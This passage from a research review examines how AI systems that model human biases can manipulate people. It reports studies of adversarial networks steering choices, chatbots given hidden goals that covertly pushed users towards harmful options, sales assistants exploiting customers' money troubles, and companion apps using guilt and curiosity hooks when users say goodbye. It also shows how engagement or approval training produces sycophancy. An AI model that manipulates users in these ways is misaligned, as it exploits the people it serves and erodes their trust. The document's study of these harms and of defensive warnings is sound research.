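Another experiment tested the two parts of the feedback, waiting times and information, separately and together. People who got both scored 87.5, against 75.8 for people who got no feedback. Neither waiting times alone (77.7) nor information alone (71.8) made a significant difference. Showing people a better way to plan therefore wasn't enough, at least in a short session. In a further experiment, people kept using the strategy in settings where it had no particular advantage. Callaway and colleagues want that problem solved before anyone uses such software in the real world.

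These six main experiments make the basic result fairly solid, but one team ran them all. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* analyses data from 164 people who received the same three kinds of feedback. It was meant to test a way of tracking how people plan, so it is related evidence but does not replace a replication by another team.

### Matching the help to the bias

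Information suits a person who has the right goal and plans well but is missing a fact. It is the natural remedy when a driver has overlooked or misjudged ice, or has forgotten about it, though a reminder needs to come shortly before the decision. The road and simulator studies partly support this, since drivers found timely warnings appropriate and highlighting made them more aware, but the studies do not show that fewer drivers crash.

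Commitment to a goal is harder to correct with facts alone. The driver on her way to the office may know about both the online meeting and the café but not have compared them. A prompt to compare the two would suit her better. A similar prompt worked for people who were sticking to a poor method for solving word puzzles, though it is less clear whether it also works for goals. For short-sighted planning, the system should offer practice if the same kind of decision keeps coming up, because the benefits of training fade quickly as tasks become less alike.

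More facts do very little to help people resist temptation, because they usually know them already, as smokers do. Changing the environment is more promising, especially if the person arranges the change herself. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *The citizen choice architect*, call this *self-nudging*. Evans and colleagues' sophisticated planner does something similar when she takes the long way to the café to avoid the doughnut shop. A navigation app could offer her that route if she had asked for it in advance, and her request would be a better guide to what she wants than the app's own guess. The pension results show that changing the environment can have a large effect, but they mostly concern people who put off a dull decision, so they are weak evidence about cravings.

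A system should act for the person when information would come too late or wouldn't have a lasting effect. This kind of help has the least evidence behind it. The assistant in the T-shaped maze only suggested moves to simulated users, and none of the road or simulator trials tested a system that overrode the driver. Before letting an assistant take control of a car because of an estimated bias, a carmaker would need trials that count both the crashes it prevented and the times it overrode a driver who had seen the ice and meant to cross it.

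## How well can a system that models biases exploit them?

A toll company could use Banerjee and colleagues' model of attention to hide a surcharge from a driver by splitting it into smaller ones. Suppose the driver tends to ignore roadside signs, which the model represents with a weight of −11, and a sign announces a surcharge she could avoid by turning off. If noticing the sign is worth 20 points to her, the odds that she notices it under the model are e²⁰⁻¹¹, or about 8,100 to 1. If the company splits the surcharge into four, each with its own sign that is worth 5 points to notice, the odds for each sign fall to e⁵⁻¹¹, so she would notice each one about once in 400 trips.

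Banerjee and colleagues tested their model only on simulated drivers, so it is unclear whether this would work on real drivers. The systems researchers have tested on people contain no such description of a bias. They find what works by trial and error, or learn it from the way people write.

### A program that learned to steer people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) gave an early demonstration. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate people by predicting each person's next choice in a simple task from their earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second network, the *adversary*, on this imitation, because training it on people would have taken far too many rounds. The adversary controlled what the imitation saw or earned, and the researchers rewarded it whenever the imitation behaved as they had specified.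 Finally, they used the trained adversary on new people.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiling face, worth a cent, if the one they chose paid. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make people favour one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time.

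The adversary did this by placing the other square's rewards on turns when people were unlikely to choose it. Suppose it puts the target's rewards on turns when a player has an 80% chance of choosing the target, and the other square's rewards on turns when she has a 10% chance of choosing that square. On average, she then collects 25 × 0.8 = 20 rewards from the target and 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 from the other square. The adversary also used players' habits. One simulated player tended to return to the target right after the other square gave no reward, so the adversary put a reward on the other square for that next turn.

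The adversary needed an accurate model of people to steer them well. In simulations, the adversary trained on the network that imitates people got that network to choose the target 76.4% of the time. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm got the same network to choose it only 58.1% of the time.

In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape but not when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it couldn't see how each person was doing. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make errors. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

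The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could send some of them to a partner. The researchers tripled that amount, and the partner decided how much to send back. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible in the partner's role, repaid people generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned more than a partner that repaid random shares. Another adversary, trained the same way but to make both players' earnings as equal as possible, left a smaller gap between them than the random partner did.

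These results show that a system can steer people without a list of their biases. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the imitating network had learned general versions of familiar biases from the choices it was trained on. It is less clear how much the steering hurt people. A player who favours the square that has rewarded her is behaving reasonably, and people made few extra errors in the task with the shapes. The investment game comes closest to showing exploitation, because the adversary gained at the other player's expense.

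### Spotting the steering afterwards

George, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Attractor Inversion*, looked for traces of this kind of steering in people's choices. They fitted a very small neural network to each person's behaviour and used it to work out the preference they would settle into if the same thing kept happening, such as choosing one square and getting nothing. Without an adversary, this preference was −0.24 in log odds, or choosing the square about 44% of the time. With an adversary, it was +1.11, or about 75%, so the steered players had come to favour a square even when it repeatedly gave them nothing.

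An auditor could therefore fit such a network to a user's records and flag the user if their preferences had moved outside the normal range. The auditor would need records from people whom nobody had steered, and would still have to rule out other causes of an unusual pattern. So far researchers have tried the method only on two simple tasks, both much simpler than shopping online.

George and colleagues could also predict, before any steering began, who would be easy to steer. The correlation was −0.60, so the network's measure of a person's initial tendencies accounted for about a third of the variation. The 36% of people who resisted started with almost no preference. A company could use this prediction either to protect its most susceptible users or to target them.

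### Assistants with a hidden goal

A system can influence someone in many more ways through conversation than through the timing of a reward. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss decisions with an assistant built on the language model GPT-4o. Some decisions were about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others were about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For the fitness tracker, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget and one with a costly subscription.

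One assistant was neutral. Another had instructions to secretly steer people towards a particular harmful option, with a promise of 100 points for success. A third had the same hidden goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as guilt, charm and false urgency. People rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
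|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the assistant helpful, money | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the assistant helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, money | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

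(For the money decisions, the paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal. The difference is large either way.)

The list of tactics didn't make the assistant any better at getting people to switch, and more people became suspicious of it. Sabour and colleagues' conclusion that a hidden goal is enough to do harm goes a little too far, because the simpler assistant also had instructions to reason about the person's beliefs and emotions and to consider weaknesses linked to her personality, and it had her scores on a personality test. The experiment shows that GPT-4o didn't need a list of tactics, but it doesn't show how GPT-4o would have done without any prompting to look for weaknesses.

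The decisions were also hypothetical. Participants chose among unbranded products for an imaginary shopper and lost nothing by choosing badly, so they might be more careful with their own money. On the other hand, the researchers excluded anyone with a mental health condition, so the study can't show how much harm such an assistant would do to people who may be easier to manipulate.

### How often a model manipulates and how far people move

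If a list of tactics adds so little, counting tactics may be a poor way to judge how dangerous a system is. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. They ran one study each on public policy, investment and health supplements in the UK, the US and India.

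A third of the participants read a set of one-sided cards. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy or put more money into a risky fund. The researchers told the model to use manipulative cues with half of these people. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The researchers measured whether people changed their minds or became firmer in their views, and whether they would act on those views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

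The researchers had another language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The tested model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when given only the goal, with no instruction to manipulate.

The version of the model told to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the version given only a goal, but this had little effect on the policy participants. Both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. In the investment studies, telling the model to manipulate made more people firmer in their views, but it did not significantly increase how many changed sides or staked their bonus. The instruction mattered more in health,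 where the version told to manipulate changed more minds than the other version or the cards. The version given only a goal was worse than the cards at making people firmer in their health views.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged others or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, so these correlations don't show that guilt backfires. The researchers also tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests.

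Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to manipulate and its success in changing people need separate tests. Their evidence supports this, but it doesn't establish how much of the change, if any, was due to manipulation. A chatbot that answers questions may persuade people better than a card because it gives them more relevant arguments. The effects were strongest in investment and weakest in health, perhaps partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures, so findings from one country may not apply well to another.

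### Using what a customer reveals

A manipulative assistant could do more damage if it adjusted its approach to each person. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do this when they work for a seller. In one of its 540 scenarios, an airline offers a customer either a $420 refund or a voucher worth $150. She says money is very tight and asks which to choose. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it gave her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

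The researchers compared such customers with others who wrote the same message but said that money was no problem. They counted how often a reply used the customer's situation to push the seller's option, and measured targeting as

targeting = (rise with the goal, vulnerable customer) − (rise with the goal, other customer)

Suppose the goal raises the rate from 4% to 25% for customers who are short of money and from 1% to 12% for those who aren't. Then targeting is 21 − 11 = 10 percentage points. Subtracting the second rise removes the part of the increase that comes from the model being pushier with everyone.

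Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the seller's option and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do it. Across the nine open models, targeting was 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money trouble, compared with 19.4 and 21.6 in the newest Gemini model. The models usually offered distressed customers emotional relief, and told those short of money that the expense was a saving or an investment. None of the instructions mentioned these tactics. The models presumably learned them from the sales talk and advice in their training data, but the study did not test this.

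Not all models behave this way. GPT-6.1-sol followed the seller's goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. GPT-5.4-mini followed it in 31.3% when its instructions stated the goal openly, but it was less likely to use a customer's situation against them when that situation was money trouble.

Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not what customers did, and distress and poverty are not cognitive biases. Still, a model that adapts its sales pitch to a customer's troubles could probably adapt it to her biases. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that knowing a user's biases and emotional weaknesses helps a system that learns individual preferences choose the arguments and wording she finds hardest to resist.

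It is uncertain how much such knowledge adds. In earlier experiments that Akbulut and colleagues review, Matz and colleagues found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects from personalisation. These studies were about persuasion in general and did not test a system that had estimated a person's bias and tried to exploit it.

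### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer users a chatbot as a friend or partner, and most earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations, 200 on each of six popular apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply was manipulative.

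On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies to goodbyes (37.4%) were manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is built for wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative. The abstract of the 2025 version gives 43%, which doesn't match the 37.4% counted here. In a later abstract for a talk on the work, De Freitas (2026) writes that over a third of replies to goodbyes were manipulative.

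This is a share of goodbyes, not of all conversations. In separate records from three chatbots, people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in long ones. If users of the five apps say goodbye in 12% of conversations, they would get one of these replies in about 4 or 5% of all their conversations. That would still affect many people, since Chai and Replika have millions of active users, according to Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025).

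The researchers then ran three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, chose a farewell message and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The table gives the averages after the reply.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
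| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretending to hold the user back by the arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Protesting that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claiming to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, counts messages sent after the hint, and it is so large partly because people sent almost none after a neutral farewell. The hint led people to send three or four more messages and stay for less than another minute and a half. That is a small loss of time in one evening, but it could add up over months of use.

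Statistical tests linked the extra messages to anger with all five manipulative replies, and to curiosity when the companion hinted at something more. People didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, so many of the extra messages were attempts to end the conversation. Some people apologised or promised to come back later, as they might with a human friend.

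A second experiment found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a close relationship. In the third, 1,137 people read one of the replies and imagined that they used the app. Those who read the claim to exist only for the user, or the attempt to hold the user back, were much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. De Freitas and colleagues found no significant difference on either measure between the neutral farewell and the hint, which was the tactic that had held people longest.

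These participants were paid to talk to a chatbot they didn't know, and a lonely person who has used the same companion for a year may react quite differently. The audit also doesn't show why the apps' chatbots write such replies. Designers may have asked for them, the underlying language models may have imitated clingy characters in fiction, or a company may have trained its model to keep people on the app. On three of the apps, the researchers also chose from popular characters, and characters that keep people talking may be more likely to become popular.

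### How training finds a weakness that nobody described

That last possibility doesn't require anyone at the company to know about curiosity or guilt. Suppose an app tries out different replies to goodbyes, counts the messages that follow each, and updates its replies by the rule

new share ∝ old share × exp(η × messages that follow)

where η controls how fast the system learns. Say that it starts with a neutral farewell 99% of the time and the hint 1% of the time, perhaps because the hint appeared in some dialogue it was trained on. With the averages from the experiment and η = 0.5, each round of training multiplies the odds of the hint by exp(0.5 × 3.37), or about 5.4. Its share rises to 23% after two rounds, 61% after three and 98% after five.

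Nothing in this calculation represents a bias. The system only needs a few replies that happen to exploit one and a score that rises when they do. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary worked in much the same way, except that it was trained against a model that imitated people.

Training for longer-term loyalty might not solve the problem. If people behave as they said they would in the third experiment, a system trained to keep subscribers would learn to stop acting clingy but could go on manipulating them with the hint, since they don't object to it.

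Training an assistant to win approval is risky for a similar reason. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, 86.4% of people found the assistant with a hidden goal helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral one. Training on these ratings would do almost nothing to discourage manipulation. The assistant would also learn the raters' biases, as happens when developers train language models on people's choices between answers. Many developers repeatedly retrain their models on new user feedback, as *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes, and OpenAI has linked this kind of training to *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

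Experiments suggest that the effect can go beyond flattery. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Williams and colleagues in which language models trained on user feedback learned to target the users who were easiest to manipulate. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found that models became misaligned when trained to compete for an audience's approval. The audiences were simulated, and the paper notes that real people might do better because they can check claims elsewhere and punish a model for making things up. There is less direct evidence from products. The audit of companion apps found manipulative replies, but it does not show how the companies trained their models. The training experiments also do not measure how often such behaviour arises in apps that people use.

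*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents a theoretical model of an adviser that knows more than the user and cares about both accuracy and how well off the user feels. The adviser therefore has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what she would like to believe. A user who doesn't expect this mistakes the tilt for information. Even a user who expects it, and can correct for the predictable part, learns less than she could because the advice responds less to the facts.

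The same could happen to the driver who passes the café on her way to the office. If her assistant learns from the ratings she gives it after each trip, and she likes to hear that carrying on was sensible, it will tend to tell her so. Even if she knows it flatters her, she may not be able to tell on which mornings she should have stopped.

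## What separates helping a biased person from manipulating them?

In the fishing-net game, better alternatives influenced people less and less as their nets filled. The designer of a study app can use this bias by dividing a long chapter into short sets of questions, so that a student is usually close to finishing a set and is less tempted by her phone. The designer of a phone game can use the same bias by interrupting a player just before the end of a level and selling her what she needs to finish it.

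Suppose both designers have the same accurate human model, which predicts that people carry on 75% of the time when they have nearly finished something and 40% of the time when they have just started. By the student's own standards, carrying on is worth 6 and switching to videos is worth 1. By the player's own standards, playing on is worth 2 and going to bed is worth 10. The game company earns €1 whenever the player plays on.

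| Design | People who carry on | Value to the student | Value to the player | Game's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete | 75% | 4.75 | 4.0 | €0.75 |
| Just begun | 40% | 3.0 | 6.8 | €0.40 |

Each designer picks the design d with the highest value of

Σ P(behaviour | d) × V(behaviour)

The human model supplies only P, the probability of each behaviour, while whoever built the system supplies the values V. A more accurate model would make the app more helpful and the game more profitable, but it would not show whether either is manipulative.

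Whether designers help or manipulate a biased person depends on how they use the bias. A student who opens a study app has already decided to pass her exam. Someone who opens a game may have wanted only ten minutes' rest until the game gave her the goal of finishing a level. Profit doesn't separate the two cases, since the study app may charge a subscription. But if the app's owner measures success by days of use, it could easily nag the student to keep a streak going after the exam.

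If the designers explained their methods, the student would probably be glad to hear why the sets are short, because she installed the app to help her finish. The player would probably resent learning that the game stops her when she is least likely to think of bed. The test is whether people would still agree to the method, because a method can keep working on people who know about it. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite a shopping experiment in which "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence. In another, people who correctly recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

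How easily people can stop also matters. The app can save a half-finished set, while the game can make the player lose the level if she leaves. But an easy exit is only weak evidence against manipulation. Users of companion apps could close them at any time, and hints that there was more to say still kept them in the conversation.

### Worse off by her own standards

Armstrong and Mindermann propose a definition that doesn't require judging secrecy or motive. Under this definition, a system overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her actual behaviour leads to high regret by that reward function. Interrupting the player near the end of a level leaves her with 4.0 when the game could have left her with 6.8, so the regret is 2.8. Giving the student short sets has a regret of zero. They use the definition to distinguish informative advertisements from manipulative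 ones, and it also covers propaganda, drugs and forced brain surgery.

They point out that the regret measure has no neutral starting point. An app that could have divided the chapter but didn't has a regret of 1.75. If that is high enough to count as overriding the student, then by that measure the app overrode her by leaving her alone. Most people would call that unhelpful at worst.

The definition also permits too much, because the regret would be zero if an assistant could make the student revise perfectly by locking her in her room. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. They also describe the "darker side" of other researchers' earlier argument that a robot should not always obey an irrational person, which is that the robot that best served the person's preferences would take control away from that person.

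Applying the definition requires knowing her reward function, which nobody can read off her behaviour without further assumptions. Uncertainty about it can even give a well-meaning assistant a reason to manipulate. Say that an evening is worth 10 to a woman if the assistant leaves her alone. If it gets her hooked on a game, the evening is worth 9.5 by her old standards and 100 by those of a devoted player. An assistant that gives a 1% chance to the idea that her new enthusiasm is what she really wants in that state would calculate

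0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4

and get her hooked. The trick works whenever the system can find a want that is very easy to satisfy and doesn't conflict much with the old ones.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) surveys earlier definitions of manipulation and finds four recurring elements. No single element is enough to distinguish manipulation from help, and each is hard to measure.

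A system has an *incentive* to influence people if changing them raises its reward in training. For example, a video service that trains its recommendations on viewing time has an incentive to lure people into long series, because viewers who have already spent hours on a series tend to keep watching. But a program that chooses the order of maths exercises is also rewarded for changing what students believe, which it must do to teach them. An incentive to influence people is therefore a reason to check a system for manipulation, but it isn't enough to define manipulation.

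Carroll and colleagues say a system *intends* an effect if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. This definition implies nothing about consciousness. Henry Ashton, a co-author, had earlier proposed a stricter test based on criminal law. The system must have had alternatives, been able to observe the result, foreseen that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it.

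By that test, a program that learns which replies to a goodbye keep people talking by counting the messages that follow has no intent, because it doesn't foresee anything. But dropping the intent requirement would also condemn a system that hit on a manipulative reply once while trying replies at random. A workable compromise might be to ask whether the system manipulates people reliably. If training has reinforced a manipulative reply until it appears nearly every time, the reply is no longer an accident, even if nothing in the system resembles a plan.

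*Covertness* is how unaware a person is of the way a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) object in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that guilt trips are a classic form of manipulation but can be quite open. The objection seems right. A user whose chatbot pleads with her to stay knows what it is doing, and "coercion" is too strong a word because she can still close the app.

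Covertness also has degrees. The player can see the progress bar and the price, but she may not know why the offer came at that moment, and she doesn't know what the company's data show about people like her. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a general rule for how much of this a person must be unaware of before the influence counts as covert.

That leaves *harm*, which has to be judged against a baseline. If the baseline is how the person was before, every change looks suspect, including what she learns from the news. If it is how she would have developed without the system, and half her friends use it, someone has to decide whether they would be without it too. Someone also has to decide which changes are bad, which is a political decision when the changes are to her political opinions.

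The study app and the game both have an incentive to influence people, and their designers may have planned both equally carefully. The two differ in how much the user understands and whether she is worse off, the two ingredients that depend most on judgement. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people directly. A social network could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, use the answer in its recommendations, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. A company that profits when users spend more time than they want has a reason not to ask.

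### Is there a true preference to serve?

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudging with a simpler answer. They approve of steering people if it makes them better off "as judged by themselves" and leaves every option open. Their best-known example is a cafeteria, where customers tend to take whatever comes first. The manager has to put something first, so she can't avoid influencing them. She may as well start with the fruit and leave the cake within easy reach. Thaler and Sunstein also say that a government should not use a nudge it would be unwilling to defend in public, a condition much like the disclosure test.

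The argument that influence is unavoidable works well for cafeterias and default settings. It is weaker for a system that watches one person and chooses when to intervene, because it could usually have done nothing. Even defaults can be controversial. Carroll and colleagues note that registering people as organ donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, because of inertia and the effort of opting out, and that one could say this harms autonomy even if the result is good.

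The economist Robert Sugden raises a deeper objection with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). To judge that a customer would be better off with fruit "by her own judgement", the nudger has to imagine her without her errors. This assumes that the biased person has an inner rational self with settled preferences. But a customer who takes whichever food comes first may have no settled preference for the display to distort. Even if she had perfect attention, memory and self-control, and knew everything about cake and health, she would still have to decide how much each matters to her today.

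Experiments give this some support. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form their preferences on the spot. Patients favour a treatment more when they hear how many people survive it than when they hear how many die, though the odds are identical. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. After choosing, they often value the chosen option more, mostly when they had no strong preference beforehand.

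How much Sugden's objection matters depends on the bias. The driver who hasn't noticed the ice lacks a fact that she would want to know on almost any view of what she really wants, so the objection hardly affects the case for warning her. It is much stronger against a system that decides she "really" prefers a café to her office, or fruit to cake.

The objection doesn't excuse the game either. If the player has no settled preference between bed and another level, the 10 and the 2 in the table are made up, and Armstrong and Mindermann's definition can't be applied. We can still ask whether she agreed to let a company profit from her indecision, and whether she would agree if she understood how. Consent to the method therefore seems a firmer basis for distinguishing help from manipulation than a guess about her hidden preferences.

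### When help changes what a person wants

Consent also has a weakness, because influence can produce it. The student might take up statistics only to pass an exam, come to love it with the app's help and give up her plan to study law. The app has led her away from what she originally wanted, but she is now grateful for it. A casual player who now spends every evening on the game may be just as grateful. Judging influence only by people's earlier wishes would make education suspect, while judging it only by their later wishes would let a system justify any influence strong enough to make people approve of it.

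Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will change what people want and propose to limit how. They treat a person's preferences and beliefs as part of the situation that a system affects, along with the outside world. The system may then try to improve her wellbeing only in ways that satisfy five constraints:

- It must not deepen conflict between her layers of preference, such as momentary wants, practical goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
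- She must not reject the path she took when she looks back on it from the end.
- It must not shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would otherwise have developed.
- It must not increase the factual errors on which her preferences rest.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The rule about factual errors is the easiest to apply. It permits a warning about ice and forbids a false claim that a product has almost sold out. It also permits changing some preferences. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' views of how they want to learn rest partly on mistaken folk theories, and that correcting those theories changed their views. However, the rule doesn't apply to the game, because the player may have no false beliefs.

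Looking back from the end is less of a safeguard than it sounds, because the person who looks back has the preferences that the system helped to form. The limit on influence is supposed to cover this gap. It adds up, over time, the distance between her preferences with the system and her preferences under some baseline:

Σ distance(with system, baseline) ≤ B

Suppose the student would otherwise want to spend 2 hours a week on statistics and now wants to spend 5. The distance is 3 hours each week, or 30 over ten weeks. A craze for a game that adds 10 hours a week for a fortnight comes to only 20. Any budget B large enough to allow her lasting interest therefore allows the craze too, and the longer she stays interested, the more of the budget she uses. Kanwal and Tran add a limit meant to slow change down, but as they write it, it caps the distance at each moment, so an overnight change passes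 as easily as one that takes a year.

A better formula could fix those faults, but choosing the baseline is harder. For a recommendation service, it might be very little intervention, and for a teaching program, what a human tutor would have done. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention suits cases where the danger is manipulation, but not those where a person's path already includes addiction or violence. They leave open how large each limit should be, how to measure preferences that nobody can observe, and which changes count as improvements, which is most of the original problem. General caution doesn't resolve that last question. They recount that Carroll and colleagues later examined a rule that a system should act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every standard the person might come to hold. In practice, a system following this rule would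 often do nothing.

Their paper is a workshop proposal without experiments. For now, it is mainly useful as a list of decisions a designer has to make and would otherwise make without noticing.

### Should a system talk people out of their goals?

Goal commitment is an example of these difficulties. If stubbornness about a goal saves people effort, protects them from temptation and keeps them motivated, then a system that corrects it in one task may weaken a tendency that is useful in others. Holton and colleagues mention people who get trapped in hours of gaming to reach just one more level, but the same tendency helps a student finish a dull chapter.

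Just asking whether she wants to continue can do harm. Suppose that each evening she reconsiders, there is a 10% chance that a passing temptation makes her give up the course. If the app asks her on 20 evenings, she has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of finishing. If it asks once a week for four weeks, she has a 66% chance. Philosophers call the policy of not reopening a decision in weak moments *rational non-reconsideration*, as Holton and colleagues explain in their review. People seem to have some built-in help with this. In one study they cite, reminding people of the goal of studying made them slower to recognise a tempting word such as "basketball".

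The weekly question may leave a student on the wrong course for several more days. A sensible compromise would treat news about the goal differently from news about alternatives. If the university cancels the exam, the app should tell her at once, because she no longer has a reason to study. If friends are going to the cinema, it can stay silent, provided she asked it to keep distractions away. Broader questions about whether the course still suits her can wait for a date she picks in advance, when she has no immediate temptation to stop studying.

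This would also settle what to do about the driver passing the café. Because the meeting is online, her trip has lost much of its purpose, so the assistant should remind her that the meeting is online and mention the café once. If she drives on, the assistant has little reason to keep asking.

The game's designers have no such case for protecting the player's commitment. They created the goal, chose the moment when it would be hardest to drop, and earn money when she keeps to it.

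### Warnings tested on people

Users might get a warning when a system seems to be steering them, even if designers can't always tell help from manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a monitor that reads a chatbot conversation and shows an animated dog beside it. The dog barks when the monitor detects a manipulative reply. They tested it with 150 people in the US, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate them in 10 of its 28 replies, for example by flattering them, favouring one brand or claiming to have human memories.

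The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. Two groups read a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. Another two got alerts during the conversation, which one group could dismiss and the other had to answer in writing before continuing. The last group got no protection. The table shows how often people chose what the chatbot was steering them towards.

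| Protection | Followed the chatbot |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts with a forced written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable alerts made a statistically significant difference. In one choice between two real hotels, the chatbot praised the one with the lower rating and higher price. Half of the unprotected group chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable alerts.

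Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the forced reply to work best. It may have distracted or annoyed people, but the two kinds of alert did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that the forced reply made things worse. Groups of 30 are also too small to rule out a modest benefit from the briefings.

The alerts changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag replies that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted ones. Some of the effect may therefore have come from general wariness of the chatbot. The dog also barked at about four replies per person that the script had meant to be harmless, which gave people reason to be wary. Accepting a suggestion that follows a compliment isn't always a mistake, so the hotel choice is the most convincing part of the result. But nobody had to pay for the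 hotel, and people might check prices more carefully for a real trip.

A tool that shifts people's choices without raising their awareness is uncomfortably close to the manipulation it guards against. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recognise this, and warn that someone with other motives could use such a monitor to steer people or to find out who is easiest to steer. They want the monitor to be independently audited and to run on the user's own device.

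*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed warnings in a larger experiment, in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that named the chatbot's tactics, highlighted the relevant wording and explained what hidden incentive they might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface. This is stronger evidence that warnings can help, though it concerns beliefs and not purchases. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the result doesn't show whether the warnings would also make people distrust an honest one.

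### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect. But the distortion must be material and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

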